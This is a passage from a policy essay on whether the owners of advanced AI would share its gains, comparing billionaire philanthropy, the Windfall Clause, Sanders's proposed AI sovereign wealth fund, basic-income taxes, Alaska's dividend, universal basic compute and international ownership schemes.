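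People in one online exchange disagreed about whether such figures suggest that the owners of AI would share. The essay that started it argued that most people do nothing for distant strangers, however rich they become. Its author compared the hope that abundance would change this to a peasant in 1023 expecting that, a thousand years later, the French would be so rich that nobody outside France would die of a preventable disease. One commenter thought billionaires' record suggested they would share about 10%, whereas the essay seemed to imply about 0.1%. Another replied that the richest Americans had given less than 6%, even though many expected to die within a few decades and couldn't spend their money on living longer. If AI could extend their lives, they might keep even more.

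The first commenter answered that this would matter only to someone who wanted to live for an absurdly long time, around 10³⁰ years. They also objected that the essay extrapolated from people 10 or 100 times richer than others to people who might be 10⁴⁰ times richer.

The newer figures don't settle the argument, because some rich people fit each guess. The share Musk gives is below 0.1%, and some others give well above 10%. The average of 4.4% is a reasonable starting estimate for outsiders who depend on hundreds of rich people, but almost useless for those who depend on one ruler. With enough growth, even Musk's 0.06% could make everyone comfortable, but the people Forbes puts at zero would still give nothing.

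Billionaires also give money away for reasons a secure ruler wouldn't have, such as lower taxes and a better reputation. In studies with almost 5,000 Americans, Michael Kraus and Bennett Callaghan found that richer people were more generous than poorer ones when generosity would improve their reputation. A ruler might still want admiration, as Herd expects, but could order an AI to produce it.

### Evidence that would come closer

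People already have nearly complete power over animals, which can't rebel, vote or strike. Herd notes that powerful people usually look after their pets. But most people who love their pets, including many who could easily afford not to, also buy meat from animals that spent their lives crowded into sheds. Cheap substitutes might end this, as abundance might end other abuses, but it still shows that ordinary, affectionate people can tolerate a great deal of suffering they don't have to see. Most people think animals matter less than humans, so the comparison doesn't fit a ruler who regards outsiders as equals. A ruler who stopped regarding them as equals, as cousin_it fears, might treat them much as people treat animals.

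Historians could get closer to an answer by studying hereditary monarchs, who didn't have to be ruthless enough to seize power. Some became much safer during their reigns, after a rival died or a war ended. If Herd is right, they should then have treated their weakest subjects better, especially minorities whose work and support they didn't need. If cousin_it is right, their treatment of those minorities should have stayed the same or got worse. Researchers would need to study more than a few famous kings, choose the monarchs before looking at how those monarchs behaved, and separate the effect of security from that of age and growing wealth.

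Experimenters could also give rich people control over sums that matter a great deal to poor recipients but hardly at all to themselves. Participants would need to be able to humiliate the recipients as well as help them, with hidden safeguards to prevent real harm. They would also have to believe that nobody was watching. The experiment should last for years, since Herd's prediction is about what happens after the novelty of power has worn off. Even then, every participant would know that the experiment would end and that they would have to live among other people afterwards.

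## Proposals to share the income from AI

Some billionaires give away far more than others, so outsiders could hardly plan their lives around such gifts. Several proposals would instead set in advance what the owners of AI must pay. Most of these proposals respond to a forecast that income will go to whoever owns the machines, and that the rich will then stay rich and the poor will stay poor permanently.

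### The forecast of frozen wealth

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI can do all the work.

Until now, production has required both workers and machines. A carpenter with two hammers gains little from a third, so when owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and carpenters earn more. Partly for this reason, the owners' share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. If robots could swing the hammers, owners could add robots indefinitely without running short of workers, and the owners' share of income would approach 100%.

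Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. The poorer half hold around half of their wealth in housing, which could not be used to build or run robots. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

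Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two families each own $1 million and earn 20% a year on it. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half of what it earns. After 30 years the first family has $237 million and the second has $17 million. Today, someone without inherited wealth can still catch up by founding a company or getting a well-paid job, but neither would work if AI were better at running companies and doing those jobs. Poor countries have been catching up by giving their workers better equipment, and that would stop working too.

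According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replied that people found new work when machines took over farming. But that work was in jobs machines couldn't do, and the forecast is about a world with no such jobs. Thompson also thought it contradictory to imagine that AI would dominate everything while property laws never changed. That is a good reason to doubt that today's shareholders will own the galaxy, but it shouldn't reassure outsiders, who would need working laws to collect any payment.

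*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. The first could be true and the second false, for several reasons that the blogger Scott Alexander gives in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. For example, rich people might divide their fortunes among thousands of children. Alexander thinks it more likely that voters who put up with billionaires while growth depended on them would tax them much more heavily once they were immortal and no longer worked.

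Alexander also points out that a basic income could itself create fortunes. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who received $50,000 and saved half would have $25 million a year later. Someone whose payments started a year late would have about a thousandth as much, so when payments began could matter more than their size.

### Five questions about any plan

Plans to share the income differ in ways that a headline figure can hide. Five questions bring the differences out:

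- Who pays? It may be a company's shareholders, its customers or taxpayers in general.
- What triggers payment? A plan might start at once, or only when profits or unemployment reach a certain level.
- Who receives the money? Nearly every plan is national, so most of the world's population would get nothing from it.
- Who can cancel it?
- Do the recipients gain any control over the AI, or only an income?

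### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extremely large compared with the world economy. The rates rise in bands, like those of an income tax. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, the 1% rate would start at profits of about $120 billion, the 20% rate at about $1.2 trillion, and the 50% rate at about $12 trillion.

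| Annual profit | Share of world output | Payment | Payment per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | 10 cents |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | $31 |
| $24 trillion | 20% | $8.2 trillion | About $1,000 |

A company might sign because the promise earns goodwill from its staff, the public and regulators at almost no cost to shareholders today. The cost is low because the company is promising part of a $2.4 trillion profit, many times larger than any company has ever made. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American company law would probably allow directors to make such a promise. The clause is unusual among these plans because the money could go to people anywhere.

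Shareholders lose their reason to agree to share a windfall as it gets closer. OpenAI once had a more demanding arrangement, which capped investors' returns, at first at 100 times what they had put in, with everything beyond that to go to its non-profit. Alexander quotes an investor who said there was a lot of talk about removing the cap so that investors could keep more of the gains. The reorganisation of October 2025 replaced it with ordinary shares, of which the OpenAI Foundation received 26%. If OpenAI became extremely profitable, the Foundation would now be due about a quarter of the gains, instead of the nearly all it would have been due under the cap.

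No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

### Half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of AI companies now, before anyone knows how large their profits will be. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would create a government-owned investment fund. Any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI or advanced robotics would have to give the fund half of its shares.

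Companies would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the fund, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The tax would apply to every class of share, so the fund should get half the votes even where founders hold shares with extra votes. Companies such as Alphabet would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days.

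Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct by a small margin, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million people. Those payments would use all of the $350 billion, but the same money is also meant to improve healthcare, education and housing. The estimate also assumes that share prices stay where they are after the government takes half of every company. If they fell by 20%, the payment would be about $816.

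The fund would also need cash. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a blog post critical of the bill, Cameron (2026) points out that technology companies pay about a tenth of the dividends the fund would need, since they prefer to reinvest their profits. If the shares paid 0.5% a year, the fund would have to sell 4.5% of its holdings every year to make up the difference. After ten years it would own about 32% of each company instead of 50%, and could no longer block a decision by itself. The fund might still be worth more than at the start if share prices had risen quickly, but the public would have traded some control for income. Cameron concludes that the government can't sustainably have both. That goes a little too far, because a fund with half the votes could press companies to pay larger dividends, though they would then have less to spend on research.

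Seven commissioners would run the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The fund's representatives would also sit on company boards, where they would have to promote goals such as public safety and workers' welfare even at the expense of profits. Individual Americans couldn't sell shares or vote with them. They could influence the fund only through elections, so the controlling group would be much smaller in practice than on paper.

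The bill went to the Senate's finance committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but even with Democratic majorities it would need President Donald Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

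### Other public funds

Trump has also shown some interest in sharing the income from AI. In June 2026 he said he would meet AI executives to discuss giving something back to the public, who would become "very rich" (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). He hasn't said how much companies would pay or how the money would reach people.

The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies without asking Congress, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government got about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and by April 2026 the stake was worth about $36 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus*. The gain of about $27 billion equals only about $79 per American,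 and the government would have to sell the shares before it could pay anybody. In early December Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, but had not decided.

In April 2026, OpenAI made its own proposal for a public wealth fund, in which every citizen would have a stake, including those who own no shares. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes this and its other proposals as early and exploratory, and OpenAI has offered research grants to people who want to develop them. In July, OpenAI discussed a more specific plan with the government, under which it and other leading AI companies would each contribute a 5% stake. Cameron notes a later report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately denied any such plan. No fund exists yet, but the possible payments can be estimated. If the companies covered by Sanders's bill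 are worth $14 trillion in total, a 5% stake in them would be worth $700 billion, and a 5% annual payout would give each American about $100 a year.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, Liam Byrne (2026), a Labour member of parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain. It would give the public a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private project succeed. Companies would have a reason to agree because they would get help they need from the state in return. Some firms that want to build data centres, for example, can't get an electricity connection until 2033. But Britain could charge only for what companies couldn't easily find elsewhere, so the fund might capture little of the profit from AI that American companies train at home.

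### Taxes that pay for a basic income

A government can tax profits and distribute the money without owning shares in the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, a tax on the companies concerned or a higher tax on capital gains could fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Everyone could also be given an account that holds investments. OpenAI's paper likewise proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI, according to The Decoder.

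Anthropic's framework, also published as *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties its proposals to how many people lose their jobs. At about 5% unemployment, it proposes expanding investment accounts and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. At 10%, it would prioritize larger unemployment benefits. It proposes new taxes, and possibly a basic income or a public fund, only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Anthropic has committed $350 million to research and fellowships, and says it is willing to help pay for the policies.

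A trigger like this avoids paying for a disaster that may never happen. But unemployment figures leave out people who give up looking for work and anyone who keeps their job on much lower pay, so Anthropic wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of income as well. If governments wait until unemployment is unprecedented, workers may by then have lost much of the bargaining power they would need to get the tax passed.

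Whether a country can afford a basic income depends on how much its economy produces and how much of that goes to owners. If each of *N* people receives *b*, and owners get a fraction *k* of national income *Y*, the tax rate on owners' income has to be

*b* × *N* ÷ (*k* × *Y*)

Paying $12,000 a year to 343 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion. If national income is about $32 trillion and 40% of it goes to owners, funding the payments would take a 32% tax on owners' income, on top of existing taxes. If AI doubled national income and raised the owners' share to 80%, an 8% tax would be enough. A basic income that looks extravagant today could therefore become affordable under the same conditions that made people need it.

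Collecting the tax may be harder than affording it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves existing factories where they are but puts all new money into the other country. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, and in less than a year at a 100% return. Today a tax haven can't grow very large, because it runs out of workers. A haven that used robots instead could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a tax on capital would need a worldwide agreement, and they have only a faint hope that AI will help countries reach one.

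Land can't move abroad, but a tax on natural resources can raise at most what those resources earn, about 5% of world income. If the share is similar in the United States, taxing away all of those earnings would provide roughly $4,700 a year per person.

A tax on the use of AI would be easier to collect than a tax on capital, because customers are less likely to move than data centres. In 2025 Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government. On revenue of $100 billion, that would raise about $9 per American, so the rate or the revenue would have to be many times higher to support anyone. A tax on use also makes AI more expensive for hospitals and schools, and companies have to pay it even when they make a loss.

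The tech leaders who favour payments disagree on their form. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send cheques large enough to provide a "universal high income", while Sam Altman now prefers to give people computing power, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

### Whether payments survive

The plans give different people the power to stop paying.

| Plan | Trigger | Recipients | Who could cancel it | Control for recipients |
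|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Possibly anyone in the world | The company, if nobody enforces the contract | None |
| Sanders's fund | $200 million a year in AI sales | Americans | Congress | Indirect, through seven commissioners |
| Byrne's fund | Public help for a private project | Britons | Parliament | Not settled |
| Basic income from taxes | A law, perhaps tied to unemployment | Residents or citizens | The legislature | None |

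Norway and Alaska have shared out oil money for decades, so they provide some evidence about how long a legislature keeps paying.

Norway's oil fund is worth more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman, but citizens receive no direct payments from it. The government puts its oil revenue into the fund, and under a rule from 2001 it should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians first put that return at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. Three per cent of $390,000 is about $11,700 per person a year, which goes into the national budget and pays for public services. The government can exceed the limit in a recession, and parliament could abandon the rule at any time. The rule has lasted because the main parties agree on it and because Norway already had a trustworthy state and a budget surplus when the oil money arrived. The United States has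 a large deficit, so it would be borrowing to buy shares for a fund.

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend since 1982.

Alaska's dividend seems to have done a fair amount of good, though it has drawbacks. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no fall in employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people worked less while others found jobs because Alaskans had more to spend. Berman and Reamey (2016) estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year out of poverty. In *Universal Cash and Crime*, Watson, Guettabi and Reimer found that police dealt with 14% more substance-abuse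 incidents on the day after the payment, although property crime fell by 8% over the following weeks.

The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, so this evidence doesn't show how people would behave on an income they could live on. Extra spending also wouldn't create jobs in a fully automated economy.

Alaska is more instructive about politics. When oil prices collapsed, the state had a large deficit and no income tax. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting it from an expected amount of about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by the legislature, whatever the formula in state law. Walker became very unpopular. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has mostly refused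 to pay it.

Sanders's bill summary cites Alaska as a model, with a fund of more than $89 billion and a dividend of $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, when a dollar bought more than three times as much. The fund is worth about $120,000 per resident, so a 5% payout would be $6,000 each. Residents now receive about a sixth of that, and most of the rest goes to running the state. The fund's savings, which the state constitution protects, have survived, but the unprotected dividends shrank as soon as the government needed the money, even though almost every voter was receiving them.

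Alaskans could vote against the politicians who cut their dividend, and the state still needed their work. People who lived entirely on a basic income would lose far more from a cut, and could do less about it if the state didn't need their work.

### What a tax does to investment

Suppose an investor can put $1 million into a new AI company. The stake has a 10% chance of being worth $15 million and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, so it's worth $1.5 million on average and is a good bet. If the government takes half of every successful company, the average falls to $750,000, and the investor does something else with the money. The sales threshold in Sanders's bill makes this worse, because a company with $199 million in sales owes nothing while one with slightly more must give up half its shares. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if it was run from the United States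 or kept most of the same shareholders, but it can't stop people from founding the next one in another country.

A surprise tax on existing companies would do less damage, since investors can't take back money they have already spent. But they would reasonably expect more such taxes. The Windfall Clause hardly affects the investor in this example, who would owe nothing unless the company became one of the most profitable in history.

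Some supporters would welcome less investment. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and someone who thinks the race is dangerous may accept a smaller fund in return for slower development. Trammell and Patel want growth but still favour taxing capital, because they see essentially no other way to limit inequality. They concede that the tax would discourage saving, and that this would do more harm than it does now because growth in an automated economy would depend on saving. They think heavy taxes on large inheritances would do the least damage, since people care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend. About half of the money people leave is simply what they hadn't spent when they died.

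### A state that profits from the companies it regulates

The government is supposed to be a referee, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a referee with a stake in the teams causes many problems. The government might award contracts to companies it partly owns or be lenient when they break the rules. American Action Forum adds that companies could use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The possible Nvidia deal also raises a personal conflict of interest for Trump, whose holdings in the company were worth between $6 million and $71 million in September. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

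Voters would have a conflict of interest too. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, it would cost each recipient of Sanders's dividend about $100 a year. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, which is sympathetic to the bill, warns that the public would own a "profitable, but toxic, asset". Sanders answers that the commissioners must put safety and workers ahead of profit. But they would be under a lot of pressure not to once hundreds of millions of people relied on the money.

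Norway's fund largely avoids this conflict by investing only abroad and never holding more than a small part of any company. An American fund could copy this by gradually exchanging its AI shares for a mix of shares in other companies, but it would then give up its votes and much of the gain if AI companies outgrew everything else. Taxes don't remove the conflict either, since a government that takes a fifth of a company's profits also loses money when profits fall. Owning half the company makes the conflict larger and gives officials a direct way to act on it.

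### A company stronger than its government

All of these plans assume that someone can make the owners pay. A company earning a fifth of world output could hire better lawyers than any government, move to a country that needed its business, or ignore the courts if its AI also controlled the weapons. A government that controlled such an AI could just as easily stop making the payments.

Trammell and Patel think that people whose work nobody needs could still have some bargaining power, because AI may let many people cause serious damage. They think a democracy might find a safe way to turn this power into a say over laws and resources, but they don't explain how. Owners with better AI would also have a strong reason to take away other people's ability to cause damage.

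A more practical reply is to transfer as much as possible while governments are still stronger than companies. A company that promises to share profits in 2040 has many years to change its mind, as OpenAI did with its profit cap. Shares that people already hold are harder to take back. Trammell and Patel favour spreading ownership of capital itself for this reason, since people who receive only an income have no control over the machines that produce it. But a shareholder would still need a court that could enforce its rulings against the company.

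## Proposals to share access and control, within and between countries

People who live on payments from AI companies have no say over the AI that produces the money. Other proposals would give people a share of the AI itself, either to use or to help control by voting. How much power this gives them depends on who could take that share back and how many people must agree in practice before the AI acts.

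### Owning a slice of computing power

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that "universal basic compute" might replace a universal basic income. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI. According to TechSpot, everyone would get a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, Altman later imagined giving each of the world's eight billion people a trillion tokens, which they could trade or pool for a shared project. Tokens are the word fragments that companies use to measure and charge for AI use.

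In early 2025, a leading model cost about $9 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. At that price, a trillion tokens would cost $9 million, and giving that many to each of eight billion people would cost 600 times what the world produces in a year. The plan makes sense only if tokens become far cheaper, but then anyone who wanted to sell their share would get less for it. A trillion tokens would sell for $9,000 if the price fell by 99.9%, and for $9 if it fell by 99.9999%. A fixed percentage of the world's compute would probably hold its value better than a fixed number of tokens, because its owner would gain as companies built more chips.

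Since people could sell their slices, universal basic compute would work partly like a basic income whose value rises and falls with the price of compute. Its advantage over cash is that people could also keep their slices and use them to direct an AI. Villagers could pool their slices and have an AI check whether a nearby mine was poisoning the river. But people who couldn't otherwise pay the rent would have to sell, and each might reasonably think that one sale made no difference, so a few buyers could end up with nearly all the compute.

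The company would also still own the chips, decide what the AI refuses to do and be able to switch off anyone's slice. Weeks argues in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private plans like this risk replacing citizenship with dependence on companies, and prefers legislation and progressive taxes. Unless a law stopped the company from cutting people off, the controlling group would be no larger than before, however many people had a slice.

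By April 2026 Altman had lost some of his faith in basic income and wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". The choice between compute and equities matters because shares can carry votes.

### Access to the models

A simpler proposal is to let everyone use the same models under the same restrictions, such as a ban on help with weapons. Companies already sell access in most countries, but many people can't afford much of it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month worldwide in January 2025, at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's people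 also lack reliable internet access. Even in rich countries, some people can't afford as much AI use as they want, such as the middle-class writer in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (O'Malley, 2026) who considers asking for AI tokens for Christmas.

Dennis and colleagues discuss "structured access", in which people use a model through the developer's servers. The developer can then enforce rules against misuse and limit how people modify the model, which makes it safer to share a powerful model widely. But the developer or its government can use the same controls to exclude people for any other reason. In early 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Iran and Russia. Even if a billion people can use a model, they may have little or no control over it.

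Open-weight release gives users more independence. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify a copy. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded such models hundreds of millions of times. India's government wants local developers to build on them. The developer can't recall the copies later. That is good for a user who fears losing access, but very bad if the model turns out to help people make biological weapons. Herd's warning about many people controlling superintelligences applies more to open weights than to any other plan here.

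The usefulness of a copy of a model also depends on the computing power available to run it. Suppose a developer can run ten million copies at once, and a million outsiders can each run one. The outsiders fully control their own copies, but even if they all worked together, the developer would have ten times as many. The developer might also keep a better model for itself. Open release therefore spreads the use of a given model much more than it spreads control of the strongest AI.

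### Votes in AI companies

Sanders wants his proposed fund to give the public both money and "a direct role in determining the future of this technology," according to Futurism. The New Republic reports that the commission running the fund could use its shares to block AI decisions that were bad for the country. If the commission decided by majority, four of its seven members could block a decision, so the plan would add a few officials to the controlling group.

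Companies have also begun promising to give shares away. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which would hold 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to every American child. With about 72 million children and a share price of roughly $146, the gift would be worth $10.5 billion. The children would gain almost no influence, since Musk would still control the company.

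A public fund that owned half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would have only about 25% of the votes on most matters, and the founders could outvote it even if it owned all the ordinary shares. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. Shareholders would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors they elect, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could still choose a majority of the board.

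### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy shares in the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Investors from any one country might be limited to owning 20% of a company. The government of the country where the company is based, probably the United States, could still block a dangerous product or halt work on a more powerful model. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom considers today's arrangements an imperfect version of this system. He says he isn't highly confident in the proposal.

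The argument is mainly about incentives. Influential people in China or Europe who owned part of an American AI company would have less reason to sabotage it or to race against it regardless of the risks, and American shareholders would oppose any attempt by their own government to seize it. Courts also have long experience enforcing property rights, whereas a new institution built for AGI would be untested. Private investors could start at once, while a treaty might take decades.

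Bostrom argues that open investment would also be fairer than a national project. The United States has 4.2% of the world's population, so an American project would exclude the other 95.8%. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

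But the ranking reverses when proposals are compared by how few people could outvote everyone else. In the ideal national project, just over half of Americans could do so, or about 2.1% of humanity. Under open investment, votes depend on wealth. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and share ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general, so roughly 1% of humanity could probably outvote the other 99%.

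Even these figures overstate the size of both groups. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies on behalf of their investors. A national project might answer to even fewer people. As vice-president, Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt died.

Founders could also keep control of an openly owned company. Bostrom's illustration includes shares with one, ten and 1,000 votes, and founders might receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. If everyone else's shares had one vote each, founders with 0.1% of the shares would have about half the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but founders who can raise money without giving up control have little reason to agree.

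Shareholders outside the host country would also need protection from its government. Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries, and perhaps giving foreign governments a joint power to switch off those in the United States. For example, nine countries could each send a regular coded signal, and the data centres would run only while at least four signals arrived. At least six countries would have to withhold their signals to shut the data centres down. This would expand the group whose consent matters by far more than selling shares would. But six foreign governments could also threaten a shutdown to get their way in an unrelated dispute, so I doubt that the United States would accept the arrangement while it was ahead.

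### A joint international project

Governments could instead build AGI together. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund jointly. Another is Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network and based members' votes largely on how much they invested in the system and how much they used it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project modelled on Intelsat. The project's two main aims would be a monopoly on developing AGI and safeguards that make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would get a board seat, and votes would depend on investment.

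At most a few dozen officials would vote, far fewer than the shareholders of a listed company, but they would answer to different governments. A president who seized power at home would still need other countries' representatives to agree, unless the president could seize the computers. For outsiders, a small board whose members can stop one another may be safer than millions of shareholders who leave the decisions to one chief executive.

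Bostrom doubts that governments would agree to such a project in time or pay for it, and thinks an international staff would find it hard to keep secrets. A joint project also wouldn't stop rivals without a separate agreement to ban them. The Soviet Union, for example, responded to Intelsat by building Intersputnik. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a smaller option, a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments. This would require agreement from fewer countries, but would also give fewer of them a say.

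Open investment is the best option if speed matters most, because it needs the fewest changes. I think a joint project would protect outsiders better if governments could set one up, because more than one government would have the power to refuse. A purely national project is the worst option for foreigners on both counts, and it serves its own citizens well only if they can still control their government. People who own nothing and live in a weak country would have no vote under any of these plans, unless a charity or wealth fund bought shares for them, as Bostrom suggests.

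### How much a national fund would pay the world

National plans to share income exclude people in other countries. A 5% annual payout from Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund would total $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each American. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, it would come to about $43 each.

A payment of $43 would barely matter to most Americans, so American voters have a strong reason to keep the money at home. The same payment would matter much more to someone living on a few dollars a day. If the whole $350 billion went to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $500 a year. That could transform their lives, but they can't vote for the politicians who would control the fund.

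### Sharing benefits between countries

Dennis and colleagues describe three things countries or companies could share internationally: money, access to AI, and the means to build it. The motives they describe are helping poorer countries grow, letting them make their own decisions about technology, and winning their cooperation.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share because people can spend it on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. A government could tax AI profits to fund more foreign aid. But in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7% of national income. Donors would also have to choose between paying governments, which might keep the money, and paying people directly, which can look like foreigners deciding how to run a country.

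Subsidised access to AI could improve healthcare, farming and schools without each country having to train its own models. The companies and governments that provide it also gain, since cheap access attracts customers who may later find it hard to switch. China has promised to help poorer countries with AI infrastructure, and the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for training and access. But a country could come to depend on a foreign system for its hospitals and tax office, and then have to do what the supplier's government wants.

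The means to build AI include chips, data, technical knowledge and trained people. Sharing these would do the most for a country's independence, but a country needs all of them. Chips are of little use without engineers, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. This kind of sharing is also the most dangerous, since anyone who can build a helpful system may be able to build a harmful one. To reduce the danger, suppliers could rent out computing power instead of handing over chips, and check that nobody was using it to train a dangerous model. But suppliers could then also stop the work for other reasons, so the country would be less independent than if it had its own chips.

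Countries that lead in AI might share the benefits with countries that promise to follow safety rules. In the 1950s, the United States offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme, and Dennis and colleagues mention a similar bargain for AI. Such a deal could slow an AI race or speed it up, depending on what the leading country shares. Suppose a country that is behind has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing would cost it 5. Racing is worth 5 on average, so a reliable promise of 8 would persuade it to drop out. If the leader instead shared technology that doubled the country's chance of winning, racing would be worth 15, and a promise of 8 would no longer be enough.

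The promise to share also has to be believable. A leader that had won the race could stop sharing, and a country that had given up its own AI programme in return would be weaker than if it had refused the deal. Countries that could never have raced have even less to bargain with. The United States and China may help them while competing for their support, but that reason to help would disappear if either one won.

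### Resources in space

Bostrom points out that even a tiny stake might be enough if AI made other galaxies usable. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every living person could have about ten solar systems. Herd makes the same argument about a ruler instead of an investor. But Bostrom warns that others may also claim the galaxies, that philanthropists may behave differently after such a huge change, and that some people will always want more than others have.

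Countries could instead agree on everyone's share before anybody can reach these resources. As with the Windfall Clause, they would give up almost nothing today by signing. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already bars countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but it doesn't give each person a share. Shares would be worth little to people who couldn't travel to their solar systems or defend them, unless whoever used the resources had to pay rent.

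### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who pays | Trigger | Who receives | Who could cancel it | Control for recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Possibly anyone in the world | The company, if nobody enforces the contract | None |
| Sanders's fund | Existing shareholders | $200 million a year in AI sales | Americans | Congress | Indirect, through seven commissioners |
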